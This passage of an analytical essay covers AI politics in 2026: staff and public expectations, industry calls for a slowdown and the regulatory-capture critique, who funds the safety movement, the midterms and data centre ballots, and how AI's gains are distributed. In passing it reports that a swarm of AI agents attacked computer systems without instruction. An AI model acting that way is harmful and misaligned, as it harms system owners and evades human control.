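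Sun also reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and thinks this steers young people away from safety work. Technical safety research seems less affected, partly because eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers. These are one reporter's impressions, not a survey, although people speaking off the record have less reason to flatter their employer. Temperament may matter as well as money. Jones told SIEPR that entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person.

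### What insiders expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

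Interest could explain this gap, because anyone who owns part of an AI company gains if AI turns out to be very capable. But several findings suggest that experience explains much of it. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, notes that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do. People who were merely promoting a product would probably exaggerate its present abilities too. The two groups also have very different experiences at work. Among people who use AI in their jobs, 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of other Americans said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents that staff were using interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

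The answers about unemployment also count against a simple explanation based on self-interest. People who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was similar in both groups. If staff were defending their employer, they should have been more willing than the public to believe that automation would not harm employment.

However, experience can mislead. Anthropic's staff work at a company organised around AI, and a programmer who saves six hours a day with AI may underestimate how hard it is for a nurse or a plumber to save as much time.

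The comparison also has some technical weaknesses. The polling company Morning Consult recruited the 10,980 American adults it surveyed from an online panel, while Anthropic polled its 1,334 staff internally. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question, but the researchers left those answers out. Counting those people as doubting a Nobel-level discovery would have lowered the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same question in September, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%. The public's financial stake can hardly have changed in a month, so news about AI is a more likely cause.

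People with the same interests and the same tolerance for risk can still disagree about AI risk because they expect different rates of growth. The researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, which gave median growth forecasts for 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. In Jones's simplest model of growth and extinction, a person with average American consumption should accept an annual extinction risk of up to one-sixth of the growth rate. If growth continued at those rates, the typical member of the public should accept up to 0.9% a year and the typical member of staff up to about 2.9%. Jones also co-wrote Anthropic's study.

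The Pew Research Center has compared the views of AI experts and the public on whether AI will do good. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described the difference as "night and day" in an interview with Wiblin. The experts were very optimistic, while the public feared that AI would erode human abilities and become uncontrollable. Experts' greater knowledge explains this kind of gap less well than it explains the gap over Nobel-level discoveries. An expert may know more than a bus driver about what AI will be able to do, but not about whether the bus driver will be better off. Experts may also be generalising from their own prospects, which are unusually good.

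Anthropic has a stake in how people think about AI, and it now produces some of the largest studies of this. It also commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025. An outside pollster, YouGov, supplied the respondents, which reduces the room for distortion, but Anthropic still chooses the questions.

People who expect a lot from AI can also fear it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put the risk above 10% within ten years, as Trent (2026) recounts in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Some staff with a financial reason to play down the danger therefore warn of it. Trent, a blogger, cynically explains talk of existential risk as marketing for Anthropic.

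### When companies ask for a slowdown

That suspicion became a national argument the same month. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change of view, which are that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being told to. Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with China.

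Critics called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the fullest case. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all the proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. In Karpf's view, the company wants the government to make everyone adopt testing practices that Anthropic already follows, and its worries were not serious enough to delay the sale. Karpf also doubts that evaluators based at Anthropic would stay independent. Evaluators paid well by the company's backers would share its interests, and those who earned a fifth of what the employees beside them earned would eventually apply for jobs there.

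Other critics support regulation but don't trust AI companies to write it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls Donald Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, so they could need an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one a ruse.

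The usual reply is that safety rules would cost the companies money. Altman says that monitoring and formal safety cases have "significant costs" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*). He also postponed OpenAI's public share offering, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

Showing that a rule would cost a large company money doesn't answer the charge, however, because the company can still benefit if the rule weakens its competitors. Suppose that compulsory audits cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. If the audits drove the start-up out of business, the large company might gain more than the $20 million it spent.

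A speed limit that applied only to the most advanced models would hold back the leader while others caught up, which is the opposite of what a company seeking protection should want. If every company slowed down by the same proportion, the leader would keep its place and could spend less on competing. Amodei's essay suggests that companies could coordinate a slowdown without giving up "commercial advantage", so this part of the plan may not be much of a sacrifice.

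Companies that expect strict rules also have a selfish reason to propose milder ones. Independent audits and a limit on pace would burden them more than no regulation, but less than Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz points out that the midterm elections were 51 days away and that endorsing a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by someone else.

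The timing does not fully explain Amodei's position, because he had been asking for regulation since at least 2023. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay of his, describes political institutions as very slow. The companies' positions also do not follow neatly from their interests. Altman and Musk backed the slowdown and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it, although all three were behind if Anthropic was winning. Zuckerberg argued that each company already has the responsibility and incentive to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, said that market forces made new laws unnecessary. Their opposition could be as self-interested as Amodei's support.

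David Sacks, a former Trump official and technology investor, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic really wanted to slow down, they should do it without waiting for the government. They have done so in part. Both have committed to giving outside evaluators access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that Anthropic has taken voluntary first steps towards a proposed law that would include audits and speed limits, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is the company's own account, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that it has made substantial sacrifices to do some admirable things.

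But safety can also benefit a company commercially. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and good researchers are scarce, so a costly safety measure may be partly an investment in hiring.

The charge of regulatory capture is stronger when it concerns particular rules than when it concerns the companies' motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, examines a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law, and concludes that it was not clearly better than passing no bill. Legislators can judge a bill this way by reading it, without deciding whether anyone at Anthropic is sincere.

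### Who makes up and funds the AI safety movement

People who campaign on AI safety or research it outside the AI companies have interests of their own. Many came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In surveys by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, effective altruists are mostly white, male, young and university-educated, and about half live in the United States or Britain. Many are students or in their first jobs, so their prospects are better than their current incomes suggest. The surveys are only a rough guide to these campaigners and researchers, because people choose whether to take part and many effective altruists work on other problems, such as global health.

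Much of the movement's money comes from people who made fortunes in technology. The largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away the wealth of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is another major donor. Both Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic.

Sun expects billions of dollars more from foundations and from individuals who will become rich when AI companies sell shares to the public, and says these donors want to spend more than credible organisations can absorb. A charity that hopes for a grant from Anthropic's shareholders may hesitate to attack the company. It also has a reason to keep donors worried about AI, since few people would fund it if the danger seemed small. These incentives conflict, so one can't predict from funding alone whether a safety charity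 will overstate the danger or criticise AI companies too little.

Some members of the forum LessWrong try to keep their finances separate from their views. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, an informal poll on the forum, found fairly strong agreement that paying for AI is acceptable but investing in it is not, though only about 30 people voted.

### The charge of elite concern

Critics say the AI safety movement voices the fears of people whose secure incomes and good health care leave them free to worry about extinction, while others are already suffering from existing AI systems. The best-known version of this criticism came in March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter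 dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored real ones. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

The critics argue that every hearing on superintelligence takes up time that legislators could spend on a welfare agency whose software wrongly cuts off benefits. They also say that talk of machines escaping control shifts blame for harm from the companies that profit from AI to the technology itself. They object that people in Kenya and the Philippines who label data and filter violent material for low pay have little say in what counts as an AI risk. Finally, they argue that a slowdown designed in California and London could delay tools that poorer countries want. This last objection is close to Arora's argument that pessimism is a privilege.

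In the Quinnipiac University polls, most Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and people in the poorest households were more likely than those in the richest to be very concerned about AI in general. These results don't support the idea that only a comfortable elite worries about catastrophe. Sun thinks ordinary people are right to see some people in Silicon Valley as gambling with their futures, including their jobs and possibly their lives.

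Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich have also tested part of the claim about attention. They ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about individual readers, but it doesn't show how a foundation divides its budget or a parliament its time, where a dollar or an hour spent on one problem is unavailable for another.

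Defenders of the movement add that many policies serve both purposes. Independent testing can find racial bias as well as dangerous capabilities, and a law that makes developers liable for harm covers both a false arrest and a cyberattack. Poor people also have as much to lose from extinction as rich people, and they have fewer means of protecting themselves from smaller disasters.

Despite these replies, the critics' point about representation still holds, because a majority can share the movement's fear without sharing its priorities. Someone who worries about catastrophe may still refuse to delay a new malaria treatment by five years to reduce the risk by one percentage point, and the people who would catch malaria rarely have a say in what campaigners ask for. Many of the "AI populists" Sun has met see AI as the latest way for billionaires to gather power rather than as uniquely dangerous.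 They might support a slowdown but would not want safety-minded billionaires to manage it.

### Build it safely or stop

People in the movement also disagree about whether anyone should be building superintelligence. In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, along with many people who wanted their companies to stop, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No head of a leading American AI company signed a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

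People who want to build superintelligence safely argue that others will build it if they don't. Amodei considers halting development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build superintelligence first and the benefits are great. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the market and so push its rivals towards better safety practices.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026), a prominent advocate of stopping, asks whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors, and whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. He doesn't claim to know, but he argues that anyone who does this has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

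Much of the disagreement depends on how much a careful company speeds up everyone else. Suppose that, without such a company, there is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence soon and a 20% chance of disaster if they do, for a total risk of 12%. Now suppose a careful company joins the race, has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and would halve the risk of disaster if it did. The average chance of disaster if someone builds superintelligence falls to 15%. But if the added competition raises the chance that someone builds it soon to 80%, the total risk is still 12%. It would be lower if the company sped up the race slightly less, and higher if it sped it up slightly more.

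Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". No one can measure this effect precisely, so wishful thinking can easily influence estimates of it. A shareholder in the careful company has a reason to assume the acceleration is small, while an activist who has spent years opposing the company has a reason to assume it is large.

The split doesn't run exactly between people who work for AI companies and people who don't. Voters in the LessWrong poll most strongly supported pausing AI immediately if the whole world did so, gave almost no support to a pause by one country alone, and strongly opposed never building artificial general intelligence. They also tended to approve of doing safety work at AI companies. The poll had so few voters that it mainly shows that there are positions between racing and stopping for ever. But others in the movement complain that investments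 in Anthropic have corrupted the judgement of the movement's richest and most influential members.

### What a motive can show

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Huang would earn less if governments restricted AI, but that doesn't mean new regulation is needed. Nor are Soares's predictions of doom less likely to come true because they may gain him readers. If the argument or the evidence is public, anyone can examine it, and the motives of the person who produced it become irrelevant.

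Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose you think a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the company selling it would call 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones safe, its assurance should raise your estimate that the model is safe from 50% to only 54%. If an examiner with nothing to gain would call 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones safe, the examiner's assurance should raise your estimate to 82%.

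By the same reasoning, admissions that go against the speaker's interests deserve extra weight. If the company in the example says that its model is dangerous, the chance that it is dangerous is 80%, because a company with a safe model would hardly ever say so. But if Trent is right that existential risk is good marketing, a company might make frightening statements to attract investors whether or not the danger was real, and the statements would be weak evidence. Sun lends this some support, saying that the leading companies spent years emphasising risk to recruit staff and investors. Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss in this way, because Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic.

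Few outsiders can inspect an unreleased model, so the public has to take someone's word for the most important facts. Proposals for checking the companies differ mainly in whose interests they rely on. Hassabis has suggested a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund, because testing needs expensive staff and computers. Musk would have competitors spend a week or two examining each other's models, since rivals have an incentive to find faults. But those rivals might also exaggerate the faults, or agree to overlook each other's. Karpf would rely on the state, and argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

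## Building coalitions across unequal interests

A government will supervise AI companies only if enough voters and organised groups keep pressing it to. Enough people worry about AI to form such a coalition, but they may want different laws. Suppose that 30% of voters mainly want limits on replacing workers, 25% mainly want data centres kept out of their area, and 25% mainly want limits on the most powerful models. Then 80% of voters are worried, but no single demand has a majority. A bill that combined all three could pass if each group cared more about its own demand than about the drawbacks of the other two demands. Opponents could then break up the alliance by giving one group what it wants.

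People can also support the same law for unrelated reasons. A paralegal who fears for her job and a scientist who fears extinction might both vote for a two-year pause in AI development. If the paralegal's firm guaranteed her job, she might lose interest in the pause, while the scientist would be as worried as before.

The demands of the main groups overlap only in places:

| Group | What it tends to want | Common ground | Likely clash |
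|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in exposed jobs | Limits on replacing people, compensation, retraining | A slower pace, with people worried about extinction | Customers who want cheaper AI services |
| Residents near data centres | Low power bills, clean air and water, control over land | Building limits, with anyone who wants AI slowed | Construction workers who want the jobs |
| Parents | Age limits and safe chatbots | Testing and legal liability, with people worried about extinction | Firms that want young users |
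| People worried about extinction | Tests and limits for the most powerful models, or a halt | Testing, with parents; a slower pace, with workers | People waiting for new medicines or faster growth |
| Technology firms | Freedom to build, one set of national rules | Testing, which some firms accept | State laws and building bans |
| Governments of poorer countries | Affordable access, local skills and computing power | Less concentrated corporate power, with unions | A slowdown that delays useful tools |

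### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Technology companies had argued that fifty sets of rules would hold back American AI. Opponents ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who wants much tighter control of big companies. Republican governors defended their states' powers, child-safety groups wanted laws on chatbots, and unions wanted protection at work. AI safety groups feared that states would lose the power to regulate dangerous models while Congress did nothing.

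The alliance nearly split. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children and also musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. She negotiated a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on both subjects. Critics pointed out that another clause could undermine the exemptions, and Blackburn soon withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. If the exemptions had been secure, parents and musicians might have had what they wanted, leaving the unions and safety groups with fewer allies and no concessions of their own.

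This coalition had an easy task because its members only had to agree on what to stop, not on what a national AI law should contain. Their victory didn't end the dispute, since in December 2025 Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Power bills, jobs and taxes

Opposition to data centres grew out of local costs. Whether a data centre raises other people's electricity bills depends on how much it costs to supply. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. New data centres buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If supplying them adds $100 million to costs, the average price falls to 9.2 cents, because more customers share the fixed costs. If new power stations and lines add $400 million, the average price rises to 11.7 cents.

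There is evidence for both outcomes. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growing demand tended to lower average electricity prices in American states between 2019 and 2024. But in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the state legislature's auditors projected in 2024 that the industry's growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040.

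Most data centre jobs are temporary. The Virginia auditors found that building a data centre can employ about 1,500 workers at its peak, while a typical finished one employs about 50. Tax revenue can be large, but it varies by locality. In five Virginia localities with established data centres, the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue.

States often give up other taxes to attract data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites a projection that Texas's sales tax exemption for them will cost almost $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters saw the same politicians closing their schools and giving billions to data centres. So a county treasurer and an electrician may gain from a project that a family elsewhere on the same grid pays for.

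These costs have already changed who holds office. In Georgia, Democrats won two seats on the state's utility regulator in 2025 after a campaign about power bills, and in November 2026 they won a third seat, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that anger over pollution mattered too, and that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years. Most of this movement grew without help from people worried about human extinction from AI.

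### Unions on both sides

Unions bring members, lawyers and experience of long campaigns, but their interests differ. Unions of electricians and builders gain work from data centres, while unions of writers, actors, drivers or office staff have more reason to resist the AI that the data centres will run.

Unions may win protections for their members that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and secured a contract under which studios can't force writers to use AI. Some unions do support wider safety rules. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign the bill, but he vetoed it.

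A year later, in September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In October he vetoed a bill, backed by the state's union federation, that would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. If safety advocates and unions had insisted on a single bill, they might have got both measures or neither.

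### Money and votes in November 2026

Companies and campaigners spent heavily on the midterm elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred its donations from being spent on elections, though Dario Amodei personally gave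 $1 million.

The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 42% of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent even more to support him. Bores lost, and the industry's money may have contributed to his defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

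After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most on backing Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina. Her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", and she lost.

The candidates whom safety groups supported had better results, but their record is easy to overrate. In Colorado, Public First opposed Republican congressman Gabe Evans, who lost his seat. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that it also spent $960,000 in a primary supporting an Alabama Republican who lost in November. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres,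 won all six of its races. If each of those candidates had an 80% chance of winning anyway, the committee had a 26% chance of winning all six races without influencing any votes.

The swing towards the Democrats probably explains more of the election results than either side's spending. Most Republicans whom either AI camp supported in the closest races lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, which would be a landslide whatever part AI played.

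Votes on data centres themselves are better evidence, because a candidate's other qualities can't affect them. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters rejected a restriction only in Harwood, North Dakota, where it was an extra review of industrial projects. Several Ohio towns approved theirs with more than 70% of the vote.

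### How much voters cared

Campaigners have interests in this question too. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that before the vote, safety groups insisted that AI would decide races, while industry groups insisted that it wouldn't. Two days after the election, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, published a statement titled *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026).

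The polls give very different answers:

| What voters said | Share |
|---|---|
| AI or data centres are the most important issue for my vote (New York Times/Siena, October, no list of options) | Under 0.5% |
| AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country (NBC News, October) | 3% |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote for Congress (NBC News exit poll) | 56% |
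| I would oppose a new data centre in my community (NBC News exit poll) | 76% |

These results are compatible because few voters think of AI first when a pollster asks what matters most, but many agree that it mattered when the pollster brings it up. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that even more voters said the same about other subjects, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. A voter can also call data centres a major factor and still vote as she would have without them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

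A poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's explanation is that nearly all candidates had turned against data centres, so opposing them no longer set a Democrat apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been most willing to try a new message.

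The same article says that voters' main objection to data centres is the risk of higher electricity prices. If so, AI was salient to voters in 2026 largely because of household bills. That fits the research on self-interest described earlier. But the exit poll asked about "AI and data centres" together, so it can't show how many voters were thinking about human extinction.

An issue can shape the law without deciding an election. Hashim thinks AI didn't determine most people's votes, but now expects Congress to require testing and approval of the most powerful models and to override state laws more narrowly than companies had hoped. With 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. They would also need Trump's signature, which is the weakest part of the forecast.

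### Should safety advocates join the populists?

Some safety advocates want to join forces with labour and with economic populists who distrust technology billionaires. Their best argument is that many more people will vote or march over a job or an electricity bill than over the risk of extinction. The poll of registered voters described earlier found that even voters who expect AI to cause human extinction seldom rank it among their top issues. These advocates expect angry voters to build a movement against AI whether or not safety groups take part, and think groups that join early can add model testing to its demands. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) credits the defeat of data centres to people who were angry and united, and calls it just the beginning.

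This alliance might also slow AI directly. Goldman Sachs estimated after the election that temporary bans on new data centres could affect about 45% of planned American capacity. If companies moved half of that capacity to other states, the country would still build about 22% less than planned. The effect on dangerous models would probably be smaller, because a company short of computers could keep training its most powerful system and give its customers less computing power.

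Other advocates fear that AI safety will become partisan, as climate policy did. In 2008 both main presidential candidates, John McCain and Barack Obama, supported a cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits. By 2010 the idea had become a Democratic cause, and it failed in the Senate. The United States has since joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice. AI safety rules would have to outlast several changes of government, and a Republican who associates them with Bernie Sanders may oppose them however good the evidence is. Researchers who warn about dangerous models might also no longer be seen as neutral experts.

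Populists can answer that bipartisanship often produces nothing either. In 2022 Democrats passed the country's largest climate law without any Republican votes, partly by tying its subsidies to good wages for construction workers. That is close to the alliance populists want for AI. But Republicans repealed or cut short many of the subsidies in 2025, so a partisan coalition may not be able to protect the laws it passes.

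Populism about AI may not have to be partisan. Suspicion of technology billionaires united Bannon and Warren in 2025, and most Republican voters oppose data centres near their homes. Six weeks before he lost the election, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told regulators to stop issuing permits for data centres. The Ohio campaign for local bans was bipartisan. A local ballot measure helps because a Republican can vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. When the cause is part of a candidate's platform, it competes with party loyalty. Safety groups that want to avoid polarisation therefore have a reason to prefer single-issue votes and bills with sponsors from both parties, even when they work with populists.

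The other serious objection is that some of the alliance's demands may not make AI safer. A town can ban data centres without slowing the national pace of development, and rules that protect jobs may do nothing for safety. Safety advocates could spend years helping their partners win such laws and then get no help with their own. This risk is smaller if the partners negotiate one package at the start than if each group's demand goes to a separate vote.

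Hiscott and Hendrycks also describe a dispute between safety advocates who want developers to stop advancing AI and those who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. People who want a halt can work with populists fairly easily, but an alliance could be awkward for those who want Anthropic to lead. A 6,400-megawatt data centre meant mostly for Anthropic is under construction in Texas, where the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium. If the moratorium covered existing projects, Anthropic's populist allies on regulation would be blocking the company's expansion.

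Tests of political messages don't settle whether a populist message would attract more people to AI safety than it would drive away. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about AI and jobs changed policy views only briefly. Before the midterms, strategists in both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centres were performing poorly.

A better test would show randomly chosen voters one of three arguments for the same law on testing powerful models: that billionaires are gambling with everyone's future, that workers need protection, or that AI could escape human control. Half of each group would see a Republican make the argument, and the other half would see a Democrat make it. If the populist argument raised Democratic support by 10 points and lowered Republican support by 10, it would help a candidate win a Democratic primary but wouldn't help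 the law get the sixty Senate votes needed to end a filibuster.

### When caution has a price

Most polls that find large majorities for caution don't specify its trade-offs. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but respondents didn't have to give up anything in return.

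Quinnipiac's September question about safety standards, which a large majority supported, came closer to stating a downside because it mentioned slower AI development. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and for them a slower pace is a benefit. The Ipsos survey for Google gave Americans a choice between progress in science and medicine and protecting industries, and a slim majority chose progress. Because the alternative was protecting industries, the two results don't prove that people would give up safety for medical progress. They do show how much majority opinion can depend on the alternative to caution that a question offers.

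In one of the data-centre referendums, residents of Piqua, Ohio, removed their mayor and two city commissioners for supporting a $1 billion Meta project, even though the city could lose jobs and tax revenue by rejecting it. This is strong evidence that people will give up some local growth, but weaker evidence that they would accept a national slowdown, because people in Piqua can still use AI that runs on computers elsewhere.

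Opponents of a slowdown most often cite competition with China, and Trump gives it as his reason for rejecting one. The AP-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) suggests that this argument has limited appeal. Eight in ten adults gave high importance to human control of AI, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Stanciuc also mentions polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of the AI race.

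The AP-NORC respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. If 80% give high importance to human control and 45% to competing with China, at least a quarter of adults rate both as highly important. Republicans care more than Democrats about China and economic growth, so a campaign warning that AI safety measures would harm either one would strain the Republican half of a bipartisan coalition most.

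Opponents of an AI slowdown would raise all its drawbacks together. Suppose 80% of voters support a slowdown, and that slower growth, delayed medicine and losing ground to China would each lead 16% of voters to drop their support. Support would fall to 64% if the same people object to all three, but to 32% if different people object to each. Advocates could keep some of these voters by changing the policy, for instance by exempting narrow medical AI. The objection about China is harder to address, because American voters can slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

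## Who bears the costs, who gets the benefits and who decides

An AI catastrophe could kill both a shareholder in California and a farmer in Tanzania. If the technology went well, the shareholder would profit quickly, and the US government would collect taxes on the profits. The farmer might wait years for a better harvest or cheaper medicine, or never get either.

### Where the computers, users and owners are

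*Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank analysis (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), reports that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77% of the world's data centre capacity, middle-income countries 23%, and low-income countries less than 0.1%. The United States had 20,000 times as many servers per person as low-income countries.

People in poor countries use AI much less than people in rich ones. In May 2025, the average internet user in a high-income country visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as one in a low-income country. Price is part of the reason, since five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of an average person's budget in low-income countries. A lack of servers doesn't by itself stop people from using AI, because a country can rent computing power from abroad.

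World totals can hide this gap. *The Next Great Divergence*, the UN Development Programme's summary of its own report, puts nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users in developing countries. But those countries have about 6.9 billion people, so only about one person in eight there uses AI, compared with more than one in four elsewhere. The developing countries include both China and many low-income countries where usage is close to 5%.

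Within poor countries, AI mostly helps people in the best-paid jobs. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses records of conversations with Claude to estimate how much working time AI saves in each occupation, and values that time at local wages. Its index of concentration is zero if the savings favour neither high-paid nor low-paid occupations, and approaches 1 as they concentrate in the best-paid ones. The United States scores 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. By the standard formula for such an index, a country would score 0.98 if all the savings were in the jobs of the best-paid 2% of its workers.

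The gains are starting to spread. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the index fell in 53 of 110 countries. The exact scores are uncertain because the data cover only one company's chatbot, whose users have tended to be programmers, and exclude China.

The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the company shares held by American households, and most people in poor countries own no shares. Taxes on profits go mainly to the countries where companies record those profits. In 2021 governments negotiated a tax deal that included a plan to let countries tax part of the largest companies' profits based on where their customers live, but that plan has not taken effect.

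### Wages, profits and national incomes

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model how AI might change the American economy by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If GDP without AI is 100 and workers would otherwise have kept their 60%, the incomes are:

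| | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 132 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 59 |
| Capital owners' income | 40 | 73 |

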